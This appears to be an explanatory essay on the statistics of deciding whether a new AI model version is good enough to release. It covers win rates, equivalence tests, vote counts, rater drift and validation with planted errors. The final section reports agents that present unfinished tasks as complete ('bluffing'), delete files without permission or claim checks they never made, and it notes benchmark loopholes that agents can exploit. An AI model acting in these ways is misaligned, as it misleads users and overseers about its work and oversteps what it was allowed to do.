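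Import AI (2026) reports that the best automation rate rose from 2.5% in October 2025 to 16.1% in July 2026. These are the scores in The Decoder's *AI agents can now complete 16 percent of freelance jobs*:

| AI agent | Automation rate |
|---|---|
| Best at launch, October 2025 | 2.5% |
| Claude Opus 4.6 with Claude Cowork | 4.2% |
| GPT-5.5 | 6.3% |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 8.3% |
| Claude Fable 5 | 16.1% |

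Evaluators judged Fable 5 on 218 of the 240 projects because the US government restricted access to the model before they finished. Even if it had failed the other 22, its score would have been 14.6%.

When the comparator nearly always wins, it is hard to tell which of two models is better. On 240 projects, the difference between scores of 2.5% and 4.2% is four projects. Scale Labs therefore also has reviewers compare two AI agents' work directly, using the professional's work as a reference. The low scores also make its evaluators' 94.4% agreement on the automation rate less impressive. Two evaluators who each passed a random 2.5% of projects would agree 95% of the time, because both would fail almost every project.

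Even parity with a professional holds only for the tasks tested. Brand and Burnham (2026), in *What do "economic value" benchmarks tell us?*, point out that the tasks in both benchmarks are well defined and fairly self-contained, so high scores wouldn't mean AI could do the whole job.

### Better, not much worse, or equivalent

Once it has a comparator, a developer has to decide what it wants to show. Let p be the new version's true win rate among decisive votes, meaning the rate that an unlimited number of votes would give. To support a claim, the developer must rule out the values of p that would make the claim false. With a margin of five percentage points, the claims are:

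| Claim | Hypothesis to reject | What the confidence interval must show |
|---|---|---|
| The new version is better (superiority) | p ≤ 50% | All of it is above 50% |
| It is not worse by five points or more (non-inferiority) | p ≤ 45% | All of it is above 45% |
| The two are equivalent | p ≤ 45% or p ≥ 55% | All of it is between 45% and 55% |

A confidence interval is the range of true values that fit the votes reasonably well. The tax company needs a non-inferiority test. The new version halves its costs, so the company has no reason to require superiority. An equivalence test could lead it to reject a version that customers like more.

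Failing to find a significant difference between two versions doesn't show that they are equally good, though people often conclude that it does. Suppose the new version wins 94 of 200 decisive votes, or 47%. The 95% confidence interval runs from about 40% to 54%. It includes 50%, so the difference isn't significant, but it also includes 41%, a win rate at which customers would clearly prefer the old version. If the true win rate were 45%, a test with 200 votes would detect the difference only about 29% of the time. *How Many Human Judgments Are Enough?* (Lee, 2026) argues that inconclusive human evaluations often have too few votes to show anything and shouldn't count as evidence of equality.

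### An equivalence test on real votes

Sander, Chang and colleagues at Meta needed to show that answers with their watermark, TextSeal, were equivalent to answers without it. The watermark hides a statistical pattern in AI-written text so that software can recognise it. In *TextSeal* (2026), they generated answers to 6,000 questions in five languages, with and without the watermark. Three annotators judged each pair without knowing which answer was watermarked. They could choose either answer, call both good or call both bad. The researchers took the majority choice, combined "both good" and "both bad" into ties, and also counted a pair as a tie if all three annotators disagreed.

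The watermarked answer won 643 times and the plain one 620 times, with 4,737 ties. The watermarked answers therefore led by 23 wins, or 0.4% of all pairs. The researchers took five percentage points as the smallest difference that would matter. They then ran two tests, one to rule out the watermarked answers being behind by five points or more, and one to rule out their being ahead by that much. Passing both establishes equivalence. With a 5% risk of error in each test, this is the same as checking that a 90% confidence interval lies between −5 and +5 points.

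The interval ran from −0.6 to +1.4 points, so the answers passed easily. They also passed separately in four of the five languages. They failed in Arabic (p = 0.06) because the interval there reached just past +5, although the watermarked answers won slightly more often.

The five points in this study are not a preference margin, because Sander and colleagues divided the difference by all pairs, including ties. Only 21% of pairs had a winner. A five-point difference would therefore mean about 13 wins against 8 in every 100 pairs, or 62% of decisive votes. Recalculating the results from the decisive votes alone gives a less reassuring picture:

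| Language | Watermarked answer's share of decisive votes | 90% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| English | 45.9% | 41% to 51% |
| Arabic | 52.6% | 48% to 57% |
| Chinese | 53.2% | 47% to 60% |
| Hindi | 50.6% | 44% to 57% |
| Japanese | 52.4% | 47% to 57% |
| All | 50.9% | 49% to 53% |

The combined result still fits between 45% and 55%, but none of the results for individual languages does. The better calculation depends on the claim. Sander and colleagues wanted to show that readers rarely notice a difference in quality, and the many ties are direct evidence of that. A company that wants to know which version people choose when they have a preference should use the decisive votes.

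### Where the margin should come from

A developer should base the margin on how large a loss must be to matter, which it can't determine from the statistics alone. The tax company might decide that, given the savings, it can accept 55 customers preferring the old version for every 45 who prefer the new one.

Yi, Nguyen and colleagues (2025), in *SFT-TA*, based their threshold on their sample size instead. They built an AI system to find themes in interviews with parents of children who have a heart condition. For one measure, GPT-4o, rather than a person, chose between the system's output and a baseline in 100 comparisons. They required a win rate above 70% to call the system reliably better than the human baseline, because they calculated that 100 comparisons could reliably detect a true win rate of 70% but not a much lower one.

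By that reasoning, 400 comparisons would lower the threshold to about 60%, and 10,000 to 52%. The system would have to be much better to pass a small study than a large one, although its users would need the same quality in both cases.

The 70% threshold also fails to distinguish a system's true win rate from its observed one. A system with a true win rate of exactly 70% would fail slightly more than half the time if it had to score above 70 out of 100. A system that won 60 out of 100 would also fail, although that result is good evidence that it wins more than half the time (p = 0.03). A 70% threshold can be sensible, but only if someone needs an improvement that large.

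Even a sensible threshold doesn't help much if the developer compares it only with the observed win rate, because a model whose true win rate is exactly at the threshold would pass about half the time by luck. Brom and Weigang (2026), in *Confidence Is Not a Promise*, found a similar problem in software that sorts inputs such as customer messages and acts on its own only when it is confident enough. A confidence cut-off chosen from observed accuracy failed to guarantee the promised accuracy in 147 of 190 evaluations. A method that used a cautious lower estimate succeeded in all 190, although it failed in some later tests on new data. The equivalent precaution for preference votes is to require the lower end of the win rate's confidence interval to be above the threshold.

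### How many votes it takes

The number of votes needed depends mainly on how small a difference the developer wants to detect. Near an even split, the standard error of a win rate from n independent votes is about 1/(2√n). The error is 5 percentage points with 100 votes and 2.5 with 400.

Suppose a developer wants to detect a difference in either direction, with a 5% risk of finding one that doesn't exist. The observed win rate must then be at least 1.96 standard errors from 50%. To have a 90% chance of getting such a result, which statisticians call 90% power, the true win rate must be another 1.28 standard errors further away. The preference margin δ therefore has to be 3.24 standard errors:

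δ = 3.24 / (2√n)

Solving for n gives Lee's formula:

n = 3.24² / (4δ²) ≈ 2.63 / δ²

For a true win rate of 56%, δ is 0.06 and the developer needs about 731 decisive votes. Halving the margin quadruples the number.

| True win rate | Decisive votes needed |
|---|---|
| 51% | 26,300 |
| 52% | 6,575 |
| 55% | 1,052 |
| 56% | 731 |
| 60% | 263 |
| 70% | 66 |

A 10-point lead on Arena's scale, which corresponds to a win rate of about 51.4%, would take roughly 12,700 direct votes to confirm.

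Many comparisons between models need far fewer votes. Among 34 pairs of models on Chatbot Arena with at least 200 decisive votes each, Lee found a median preference margin of 32 points, which takes only 26 votes to detect. Six pairs had margins of 10 points or less, and half of those would have needed more than about 500 votes. A developer comparing a new version with a good old one should expect a margin of 10 points or less.

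Lee suggests first collecting 30 to 100 decisive votes to estimate the margin and how many more votes are needed. A sample of that size can show that two models are far apart, but it is unreliable for planning a close comparison. If one model wins 56% of 50 votes, the confidence interval runs from about 42% to 70%. If the true win rate were 70%, 66 votes would be enough, but the interval also includes 50%, which would mean there is no difference to find. A developer that already knows the smallest difference it cares about can use that in the formula instead.

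When votes are scarce, Lee also recommends a fixed set of carefully chosen prompts, because preferences vary less from one prompt to another. The effect on the margins is less clear. Lee's median margin was smaller on MT-Bench, which is such a set, than on Arena (28.5 points against 32), but the model pairs were different. The result applies only to prompts like those in the set, so the tax company should sample its customers' real questions, including the badly worded ones.

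For its non-inferiority test, the company has to rule out a win rate of 45% or less. If the two versions are really equal, the true win rate is five points above that limit. A 5% risk of wrongly accepting a version at the limit requires 1.645 standard errors, because only one direction matters, and 90% power requires another 1.282:

n = (1.645 + 1.282)² / (4 × 0.05²) ≈ 857

The company therefore needs about 857 decisive votes. If the new version's true win rate is 48%, it is only three points above the limit, and the company needs about 2,380 votes. If the true win rate is 52%, about 440 are enough. An equivalence test with the same margin would need about 1,080 votes for two equal versions, because the result has to fall between a lower and an upper limit.

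### Several votes from the same person

These formulas assume that the votes are independent. Votes from one rater usually aren't, because someone who dislikes long answers will vote against them every time. If each rater casts c votes, and two votes from the same rater have a correlation of ρ, the number of votes needed is multiplied by 1 + (c − 1)ρ. For the company's 857 votes, this gives:

| Votes per rater | Correlation | Decisive votes needed |
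|---|---|---|
| 1 | Any | 857 |
| 5 | 0.05 | 1,029 |
| 20 | 0.05 | 1,672 |
| 20 | 0.20 | 4,114 |
| 100 | 0.05 | 5,100 |

With a small group of raters, extra votes eventually add almost no information. If votes by the same rater have a correlation of 0.05, 20 raters can never provide as much information as 400 independent votes, however many votes they cast, because the extra votes only measure the same 20 people's tastes more precisely. The company would learn more by asking more customers.

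The same formula applies to repeated votes on one prompt. If ten people judge the same two answers about capital gains tax, their votes are good evidence about those answers but say little about the company's other tax questions. Lee found that repeated prompts hardly affected Arena, where more than 99.9% of prompts appeared only once for a given pair of models. That check did not cover repeated raters. In the Arena data for *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, the most active 1% of voters cast 22% of the votes, though they spread them over many pairs of models.

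If the tax company limits each customer to five votes and expects a correlation of 0.05, it needs about 1,029 decisive votes.

### What the ties would have shown

The company will have to collect more comparisons than that, because some will end in a tie. Lee found that ties were more common between closely matched models, making up 11.4% of votes for the median pair on Arena but 21.1% among pairs with a preference margin of 10 points or less. Developers who discard ties therefore lose the most votes when comparing closely matched models, which are the hardest to decide between.

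Lee argues that including ties can't make a difference easier to detect, while Sander and colleagues included them because they make an equivalence test more powerful. Both are right, because they are testing different claims. A tie doesn't favour either model, so it doesn't help to show that one model is better, but it does help to show that people rarely have a preference.

Discarding ties can also make a trivial difference look important. If 60 people prefer the new version, 40 prefer the old one and 900 call it a tie, the new version's win rate is 60%. A 600 to 400 vote with no ties would give the same win rate, even though in the first case 90% of the voters had no preference.

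A win rate among decisive votes also excludes votes that reject both answers, so the new version can pass the non-inferiority test even if both versions usually give poor answers. The tax company could prevent this by adding a second requirement, for example that customers reject both answers in no more than 20% of comparisons.

### When raters become harder to please

A fixed limit on rejections can go out of date because raters' standards change. In *AI Isn't Getting Dumber, We're Getting Pickier*, Chen, Zheng and Zhu analysed 1,260,967 Chatbot Arena votes from May 2023 to August 2024. They used only pairs of models that stayed the same throughout, such as dated versions that the developer had promised not to alter. For the same pair of models, the share of "both are bad" votes rose by 1.71 percentage points a month; the average over the period was 17.1%. Fourteen pairs had enough votes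 in both years for a direct comparison, and the share rose in all of them, from 15.5% to 23.3% overall.

At that rate, if customers rejected both answers 17% of the time when the tax company set its 20% limit, an unchanged assistant would exceed the limit within two months.

The most likely explanation is that voters had got used to better AI. The rise remained after the researchers allowed for changes in the prompts, the website and the way companies ran the models. The same voters became harsher over time, and people who joined later were harsher from their first vote. We can't tell from the votes whether people wanted better answers or had become better at spotting flaws. The data end in August 2024, so the trend may have changed since.

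Voters' choices between the two answers were much more stable. In 2024, the stronger model's share of decisive votes showed no trend, and the margin of error allowed for a change of at most about two points over the period. The share had fallen in 2023, when there were far fewer votes. A threshold based on a win rate is therefore less likely to go out of date than one based on how often people find an answer acceptable.

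The researchers' remedy is to re-anchor the ratings with models that don't change. The tax company could do this in three steps:

1. It keeps a few frozen models and has customers compare them with each other every month.
2. It measures how much the share of rejections for these pairs has changed since it set the limit.
3. It subtracts that change from the share of rejections for its new version.

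Suppose customers rejected both frozen models' answers 17% of the time in January and 25% in June, a rise of 8 points. If they rejected both answers in 23% of June's comparisons with the new version, subtracting that rise gives an adjusted figure of 15%, which is within the limit.

The researchers tested this on 18 frozen models, using votes on other models' pairs to make the adjustment. Before the adjustment, rejections in these models' comparisons rose by an average of 1.40 points a month. After it, the average rise was 0.19 points a month, although three models still showed a significant increase and one showed a significant decrease.

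Re-anchoring keeps the January standard, which may not be what the company wants. If customers now expect the assistant to know about a new tax credit, an answer that would have satisfied them in January isn't good enough. The researchers therefore suggest reporting both the adjusted and the unadjusted figures. The frozen models still receive new prompts each month, so a change in the questions could also affect the ratings. To rule this out, the company could save some prompts with their answers and ask people to judge the same pairs again.

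Frozen models are less useful as the only comparator, because beating an old model by a wide margin may show only that models in general have improved. On Arena, an average model in August 2024 would have been expected to score 78% against an average one from May 2023, with ties counted as half.

### When the new version meets the old one

A developer with a model already on a leaderboard might try to save votes by comparing the old and new versions' scores. This is less accurate than it looks, because the usual formula assumes that one score per model is enough to predict every win rate. In *Similar Models, Broken Odds*, Bakshi and colleagues tested that assumption on 1.8 million Arena votes by adding a multiplier k to the Bradley–Terry formula:

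logit P(i beats j) = k(s_i − s_j)

If the usual formula were right, k would be 1 for every pair. Relative to its value for unrelated models, k was 1.37 for two versions of the same model, 1.26 for two sizes from the same generation, and 1.12 for other models from the same company. A multiplier of 1.37 raises a predicted win rate of 55% to 57% and one of 70% to 76%. For example, the larger Llama 3 model beat the smaller one in 64.7% of their decisive votes, compared with the 60.3% predicted from their results against other models.

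One explanation comes from Thurstone's theory, in which a voter picks whichever answer makes the stronger impression at that moment. Two versions of a model tend to write alike, so whatever makes a voter like or dislike one answer often affects the other in the same way. These shared influences cancel out, so the few real differences between the versions decide more of the votes.

The size of the effect for versions is uncertain because the estimate of 1.37 comes from only 17 pairs and leaves out ties. Including ties lowers it to about 1.2. Votes from 2025 also gave a multiplier of about 1.2, but there were too few to rule out 1.

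The tax company could miss a decline if it relied on scores. If the two versions' scores implied that the new one would win 46% of decisive votes, the new version would appear to be within the five-point margin. With a multiplier of 1.37, it would win about 44.5% and fall outside the margin.

Bakshi and colleagues simulated both ways of estimating the new version's win rate against the old one. These were the typical errors, in percentage points:

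| Decisive votes for the new version | Leaderboard scores | Direct votes against the old version |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 5.8 | 4.8 |
| 300 | 3.9 | 2.8 |
| 1,000 | 3.0 | 1.5 |
| 3,000 | 2.7 | 0.9 |

More votes against other models hardly help beyond a certain point, because about 2.5 points of the error come from the formula. The simulation assumes the multipliers, so it would overstate the problem if the true ones are smaller. But direct votes are safer either way, since they measure the win rate the company wants to know.

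However, similar versions produce fewer decisive votes. In the same Arena data, 44% of votes between two versions of a model had no winner, compared with 35% for unrelated models. At the 44% rate, the tax company needs about 1,840 comparisons to get its 1,029 decisive votes.

### Results that depend on a few votes

A decision based on many votes can still depend on very few of them. Huang, Shen and colleagues (2025), in *Dropping Just a Handful of Preferences Can Change Top Large Language Model Rankings*, found that removing two votes (0.003% of the total) from a Chatbot Arena dataset changed the top-ranked model from one version of GPT-4 to another.

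In both votes, the version previously ranked second lost to a much weaker model. One voter had asked how to make Python code that other people could install, and the other wanted ideas for C++ projects to put on a CV. Unexpected losses like these affect a Bradley–Terry score the most. If a model loses when its predicted chance of winning was 95%, the loss pulls its score down almost twice as hard as a loss to an equal opponent would (0.95 against 0.5).

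First place in Arena's rankings is a poor acceptance threshold, because a model can gain or lose it through a difference far too small for users to notice. The rankings still have some value. Removing two votes could change the order only because the top two models were almost level and the researchers were looking for the votes that mattered most. Removing two votes at random would probably have changed nothing.

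The tax company can check how many votes would have to change to reverse its own decision. Suppose it collects 1,030 decisive votes and the new version wins 505 of them, or 49.0%. After allowing for repeated votes from the same customers, the lower limit of the estimate is 46.2%, which is above 45%, so the new version passes. It needed at least 493 wins to pass, so 13 votes would have to switch sides to reverse the decision. If two or three votes could reverse it, the company would be wise to look for duplicate accounts and careless voters before adopting the new version.

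## Testing whether an acceptance threshold means what it claims

The tax company's new version passed its test because customers liked its answers about as much as the old version's. Saying that the new answers are just as accurate is a different claim, and the votes support it only if less accurate versions usually fail the test. The company can check this by testing some less accurate versions in the same way.

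### How many bad updates can pass

Suppose a candidate matches the old version except that it gets some extra questions wrong. Customers who spot one of these errors vote for the old version, and all other votes split evenly. With 857 independent decisive votes, the candidate passes the non-inferiority test if it wins at least 47.8% of them. These are its chances of passing:

| Extra questions the candidate gets wrong | If customers spot 30% of the errors | If customers spot every error |
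|---|---|---|
| None | 90% | 90% |
| 5% | 80% | 43% |
| 10% | 66% | 5% |
| 20% | 32% | almost 0% |

For example, if 10% of the candidate's answers contain an extra error and raters spot 30% of those errors, the candidate loses 3% of comparisons because of an error. It wins half of the other 97%, or 48.5% of all comparisons.

Collecting more votes makes this problem worse. With 5,000 votes, the candidate with a true win rate of 48.5% would pass almost every time, because that rate is above the 45% limit.

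The company can't tell which column applies to its own customers without measuring how often they spot errors.

### A validation procedure

The company could test its threshold in five steps:

1. It writes down the claim in a form that could turn out to be false. "The new version is accurate" is too vague. "At most one answer in 200 contains an error that changes what the customer owes" is testable.
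2. It collects questions whose correct answers it knows, because an accountant has checked them against the tax code, or whose results it can look up later, such as whether the tax office corrected the return.
3. It prepares candidates of known quality. Some are good versions. In others it plants errors at a chosen rate, keeping the length, tone and layout the same.
4. It puts each candidate through the usual vote and counts the bad ones that pass and the good ones that fail.
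5. It repeats the exercise with new models, topics and raters.

The planted errors have to resemble the ones assistants make. The company could take them from its records of past mistakes, such as an income limit from the wrong year or a missing exception for married couples. If it planted absurd errors instead, customers would catch nearly all of them and the threshold would look much better than it is.

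Planted errors also raise an ethical problem, because a customer might act on one. Using paid raters avoids this, but they have no tax return at stake and may read less carefully. The company could instead ask customers to volunteer to judge answers to someone else's question, then show them the corrections right after they vote.

To learn whether versions that win votes also tend to make fewer mistakes of their own, the company needs to have an accountant check the answers of real candidates, including old versions it rejected. Planted errors can't show this, even if they are realistic. If the company checks only the versions it released, it will never learn how many good ones it turned away.

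The fifth step guards against a threshold that works only on the data used to choose it. Even Brom and Weigang's cautious cut-offs failed in some tests on new data. A change in training can also raise the error rate above the one measured earlier. After Wen and colleagues trained a model to win approval, people accepted more of its wrong answers, so a threshold tested on the earlier model would have let through more errors than expected.

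Similar checks are useful for tests of AI agents, which carry out tasks with tools instead of only answering questions. In *How to Create a Benchmark*, Steunebrink (2026) reports that audits of widely used agent benchmarks often find incomplete checks of the finished work, loopholes that agents can exploit and missing statistical tests. He recommends testing the human judges in a pilot and including control submissions to check the scoring. For instance, an empty file that passes reveals a scoring fault before any real agent benefits from it.

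### What a pass is worth

Suppose the validation finds that the threshold passes 90% of good updates and 40% of bad ones. How far the company can trust a pass then depends on how many of its candidates are good to begin with. Out of 100 candidates:

| Good candidates | Good ones that pass | Bad ones that pass | Share of passes that are good |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80 | 72 | 8 | 90% |
| 50 | 45 | 20 | 69% |
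| 20 | 18 | 32 | 36% |

If good candidates pass 90% of the time and bad ones pass 40% of the time, a pass multiplies the odds that a candidate is good by 0.90/0.40, or 2.25. If 80% of candidates are good, a pass raises those odds from 4 to 1 to 9 to 1. A team whose updates are nearly always sound can therefore rely on a fairly weak test, but a team trying risky changes can't, even with the same threshold and raters.

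The error rates will be uncertain because few companies have many bad candidates to test. If 8 of 20 bad candidates pass, the true pass rate for bad candidates could be from about 19% to 64%. If half of all candidates are good, the share of passing candidates that are good could be from 58% to 83%, even if exactly 90% of good candidates pass.

### When to accept

Whether 69% is enough depends on what a mistake would cost. Let q be the probability that a candidate is acceptable, B the benefit of accepting a good one and C the cost of accepting a bad one. If the company rejects the candidate, it keeps the old version and gains nothing. The expected value of accepting is

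qB − (1 − q)C

This is positive when q(B + C) > C, so the company should accept when

q > C / (B + C)

Suppose a good update saves the tax company $20,000 a month and a bad one costs it $60,000 in corrections and refunds. The company should then accept only if q is above 60/80, or 75%. At 90%, the expected gain is $12,000 a month. At 69%, the company would expect to lose about $4,600 a month by accepting, although the update is more likely to be good than bad. If a bad update cost $180,000, the company would need q above 90%.

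*Optimal Use of Preferences in Artificial Intelligence Algorithms* (Gans, 2026) gives the same rule for any yes-or-no decision, with the loss from missing a good candidate in place of B. Gans argues that it is usually better to estimate the probability first and weigh the losses from errors afterwards. If a developer builds those losses into a predictor's training, the predictor may stop distinguishing between cases that look alike under them, and no later cut-off can recover the difference. The tax company would therefore ask the accountants how likely a serious error is, without having them allow for the savings. When the savings change, the managers can move the cut-off without repeating the tests.

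According to Gans, this advice can fail when people find probabilities hard to use. They may decide better with a simpler signal that already includes the costs. A team that reviews dozens of small updates a month might reasonably prefer a fixed pass mark, as long as someone recalculates it when the costs change.

A win rate can't replace q in this rule, because it is a share of comparisons, while q is the probability that one candidate meets a standard. A version that flatters customers might win 65% of decisive votes even though everyone who has checked its answers knows it is unacceptable. If another version gives accurate answers and costs half as much to run, it may be almost certain to be acceptable even with a win rate of 49%.

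The significance level of a non-inferiority test isn't q either. At a 5% level, a version exactly at the limit would pass 5% of the time, but this doesn't mean that 95% of the versions that pass are acceptable. To estimate q from a win rate, the company needs a record of earlier candidates. If 40 of them won between 48% and 52% of votes and 34 later proved acceptable, 85% is a reasonable starting estimate for the next candidate in that range, provided the company built it in much the same way.

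### Human parity in machine translation

Researchers in machine translation found that results can depend heavily on who judges and what the judges see. *Achieving Human Parity on Automatic Chinese to English News Translation* (Hassan, Aue and colleagues, 2018) reported that a Microsoft system had matched human translators on a standard set of news stories. Bilingual crowdworkers scored the translations one sentence at a time. The researchers defined parity as no statistically significant difference between the scores for machine and human translations, which is weaker than showing that the two were equivalent.

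In *Has Machine Translation Achieved Human Parity?*, Läubli, Sennrich and Volk (2018) had professional translators compare the same system's output with human translations. The translators saw either single sentences or whole documents, and judged adequacy (whether the translation keeps the meaning) and fluency (whether it reads as good English).

| What translators judged | Preferred the machine | Tie | Preferred the human |
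|---|---|---|---|
| Adequacy, single sentences | 50% | 9% | 41% |
| Adequacy, whole documents | 37% | 11% | 52% |
| Fluency, single sentences | 32% | 17% | 51% |
| Fluency, whole documents | 22% | 29% | 50% |

When raters judged adequacy one sentence at a time, they preferred the human translations in about 45% of decisive votes, which was not significantly different from an even split. But when they judged whole documents, they preferred the human translations in 58%, a significant difference. Some errors are visible only across sentences. If a translation gives a company one name in the first paragraph and another in the third, each sentence looks fine alone, but the reader may think the story is about two companies.

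In *Attaining the Unattainable?*, Toral, Castilho and colleagues (2018) found other weaknesses in the original test. Part of the "Chinese" text had been translated from English, and translated text tends to be simpler and easier to translate back. On the stories first written in Chinese, the human translations were better than the machine's. Professional translators also agreed with each other more than non-experts did and distinguished more clearly between human and machine work. The human translations also had problems, so the machine's output was compared with weaker human work than a claim of "parity" implies.

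In *Experts, Errors, and Context*, Freitag, Foster and colleagues (2021) changed both the rating task and the raters. Professional translators read whole documents and marked each error in the output of leading translation systems from a 2020 competition. A minor error usually carried a penalty of 1 point, a major one 5, and a passage too garbled to count as a translation 25. These penalties ranked the systems in a substantially different order from crowdworkers' scores and placed human translations clearly above machine translations. Some automatic measures matched the experts' ranking better than the crowdworkers' scores did.

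The weights are a convention, and a contract lawyer might think one major error is worse than five minor ones. But because the translators marked each error, anyone who disagrees with the weights can change them and recalculate the ranking, which they couldn't do with only an overall preference.

All these translation systems are obsolete, and current language models translate much better. The current models' remaining errors are probably harder to notice in a single sentence, so choosing suitable judges and showing them enough of the text matters more.

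### GopherCite and the option of not answering

*Teaching language models to support answers with verified quotes* (Menick, Trebacz and colleagues, 2022) describes GopherCite, a question-answering system from DeepMind. The system drafted several answers, each with a quotation from a web page, and a reward model scored them. If the best draft scored below a threshold, the system declined to answer.

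People then judged whether each answer was plausible and whether the quotation supported it. On factual questions that people typed into Google, 80% of answers met both conditions when the system answered every question. When it declined to answer the third of questions with the lowest scores, 90% of the remaining answers met both. On questions from a Reddit forum that asks for simple explanations, the figures were 67% and 80%.

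The higher figures cover fewer questions. Coverage is the share of questions that a system answers, and an accuracy figure means little without it, because a system could reach 100% by answering only its easiest question. The published percentages imply these results for every 100 questions, where a good answer is one that met both conditions:

| | Google questions | Reddit questions |
|---|---|---|
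| Good answers given | 60 | 54 |
| Bad answers given | 7 | 13 |
| Good answers withheld | 20 | 13 |
| Bad answers withheld | 13 | 20 |

On the Google questions, the cut-off blocked about two-thirds of the bad answers and a quarter of the good ones. It blocked 20 good answers for every 13 bad ones, so it is worthwhile only if a bad answer does at least 1.5 times as much harm as a good answer does good. On the Reddit questions, the harm needs to be only about 0.65 times the benefit. The same cut-off could therefore be sensible for questions about tax deadlines but too strict for film trivia. Developers can help users decide by publishing accuracy at several levels of coverage.

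None of these figures measures the share of answers that were true, because people checked each answer against its quotation, and a web page can be wrong, out of date or satirical. If an assistant says the late-filing penalty is $100 and quotes a government page from before the penalty rose to $200, the quotation fully supports the answer, but the answer is false. Menick and colleagues made the same point after testing GopherCite on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that invite false answers, where it often found sources for popular misconceptions.

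GopherCite is obsolete too, but any assistant that can decline to answer involves the same choice of when to do so. A preference threshold may even lead the assistant to guess when it should decline, since voters tend to prefer a guess to an admission that it doesn't know.

### Minimums that no win rate can offset

If a win rate reveals little about errors, a developer can check for errors separately. The fact-checks that Arena published in July 2026 suggest that this adds information, because factuality scores had only a weak positive correlation with vote scores across models. Most of the models that voters liked best lost points when Arena gave factuality more weight. OpenAI's GPT models and SpaceXAI's Grok models generally rose or stayed level, while Anthropic's Claude and Google's Gemini models fell or stayed level.

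This is consistent with the finding that voters favour more accurate answers, because models with similar accuracy can differ greatly in other qualities voters like. But it means a developer can't assume that a model ranked near the top by voters is also near the top for accuracy.

Arena's remedy is an optional ranking in which votes count for 75% and factuality for 25%. According to Arena, models with poor factuality will be "essentially unable to top the leaderboard". But in any weighted score, a high score in one part can offset a low score in another. If the final score were a weighted average, a lead of 100 points in the votes would cancel a deficit of 300 points in factuality. Arena's method fits both sets of results together, so that ratio won't hold exactly.

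Arena compares the factuality of two answers by the average truth of their claims, so every claim counts equally. An answer with nine true claims and a dangerously wrong drug dose gets about the same average as one with nine true claims and the wrong age for a church.

A separate minimum prevents this kind of exchange. The tax company could release a new version only if it meets all of these conditions:

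- The lower limit of its win rate against the old version is above 45%.
- Accountants find that it answers at least as large a share of the test questions correctly as the old version, within a margin the company has set in advance.
- The company can be 95% confident that fewer than one answer in 200 contains an error that changes what the customer owes.

To meet the last condition, accountants would have to check about 600 randomly chosen answers and find no such error. If the true rate were one in 200, the chance of finding none would be 0.995^600, or about 5%. If they found one, they would need to check about 950 answers in total and find no others. Ruling out a rarer harm, with a rate of one in 10,000, would take about 30,000 answers without a serious error. The company would do better to check more answers on the topics where mistakes do the most harm, and state a limit for each topic.

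The tax company still needs the condition on votes, because an assistant can avoid errors by refusing to answer. In Arena's factuality comparisons, an answer with no checkable claims ties with a truthful one and beats a false one, so a model that always refused would never lose. Arena relies on the votes to penalise such a model. The company could also require the assistant to answer a minimum share of questions.

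Adding a condition makes it harder for both good and bad updates to pass. Suppose the vote passes 90% of good updates and 40% of bad ones, and an accuracy check passes 90% of good updates and 20% of bad ones. If their errors are independent, 81% of good updates and 8% of bad ones pass both. With equal numbers of good and bad candidates, 91% of the updates that pass both are good, compared with 69% with the vote alone. However, the company also rejects 19% of its good updates instead of 10%.

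The improvement is smaller if the accuracy check misses the same errors as the voters. In the worst case, every bad update that passes the check also passes the vote, and 80% of the accepted updates are good. An accountant who reads only the answer, as the customers do, is more likely to miss the same errors than one who works out the tax before reading the answer.

Strict minimums can also lead to odd decisions, such as rejecting a version that is far better on two conditions but just misses the third, while accepting one that barely meets all three. That is a good reason to use a weighted score for qualities that people would trade for one another, such as speed and tone. It is a much weaker objection to a limit on wrong medical doses, because satisfying a thousand more readers doesn't make up for poisoning one.

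### What developers publish about release criteria

OpenAI's account of the GPT-4o release shows that a company can run a test without letting the result block a release. Until then, the safety tests that could block a release mostly covered harm by malicious users, though OpenAI also tested answers to high-stakes questions on subjects such as suicide and health. It used its tests for made-up facts and deception mainly to track progress, so a version could do worse on them without failing any requirement.

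OpenAI's promise to let such problems block a release makes avoiding them closer to a minimum requirement. But its account gives no pass mark for these problems and no win rate that a new version must reach. It also doesn't report how often each check has stopped a version or let through one that OpenAI later withdrew. Outsiders therefore can't work out the error rates of release decisions, although they can see which kinds of evidence count.

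A developer has reason to keep its test questions private, because publishing them makes it easier to train for them, by accident or on purpose. It can still publish the sample size, the comparator and the acceptance threshold, which reveal much less about the questions and are enough for an outsider to see what a pass means.

### Task completion and false reports of success

Agent Arena, the ranking that Arena launched in June 2026 to judge AI agents without pairwise votes, combined five signals from people's work with them:

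- whether the user marked the task as a success or a failure
- whether the user's messages contained more praise or more complaints
- whether the agent carried out corrections to the user's satisfaction
- how quickly it recovered from errors in the commands it ran
- whether it tried to use tools that don't exist.

The site chooses at random which model runs each session and compares each model's results with the average for all models, so a difference in a signal is probably due to the model. But randomisation can't show that the signal measures whether the work is good. Arena's June account gives margins of error for the signals, but no comparison of the signals with independent judgments of the finished work.

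The first three signals still depend on what the user notices. Arena found that agents usually cover every part of a multi-part request, and that when they fail, they typically leave one part incomplete. More rarely, an agent presents the incomplete work as finished, which Arena calls "bluffing". Suppose two agents each leave 10% of tasks unfinished, and users mark a task as a failure whenever they know it is unfinished. One agent always admits it. The other hides it half the time, and users notice 40% of the hidden cases. The honest agent gets a success rate of 90% and the other gets 93%.

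Arena has since begun to measure such behaviour directly. According to Arena's *Product Changelog*, its Alignment Index of October 2026 covers unauthorised actions, false attribution and deceptive completion. Arena compared 27 models over 90,000 sessions and found that newer generations did better, with GPT-6.1 Sol, Claude Opus 5.5 and Grok 4.7 among the best. Even so, leading models sometimes deleted files without permission or claimed to have made checks they had not made.

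Rare behaviour is hard to measure because even a good detector's false alarms can outnumber its correct detections. Suppose 2% of sessions contain a false claim of completion, and a detector catches 90% of them but also flags 3% of honest sessions. Of 1,000 sessions, it would flag 18 correctly and about 29 wrongly. Validating such a measure requires people to examine a random sample of both flagged and unflagged sessions, with access to the files and the record of commands. If the detector is itself an AI model, they should also check that it judges its own developer's models by the same standard as others. In a separate study, Arena found that AI judges preferred their own answers 70% more often than people did.

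Publishing each signal separately also helps. In Arena's *Coding Index* (2026), which covered 69 models in late November, Claude Fable 5.2 led Claude Opus 5.5 by 107 points overall but by only 4 on task completion. Claude Sonnet 5.5 came first on task completion and third overall. So most of Fable's lead seems to come from the other signals, which are praise, response to corrections and reliability with commands. A company that mainly wants finished tasks might choose Sonnet, whose typical task cost about $8 on the site, compared with $33 for Fable.

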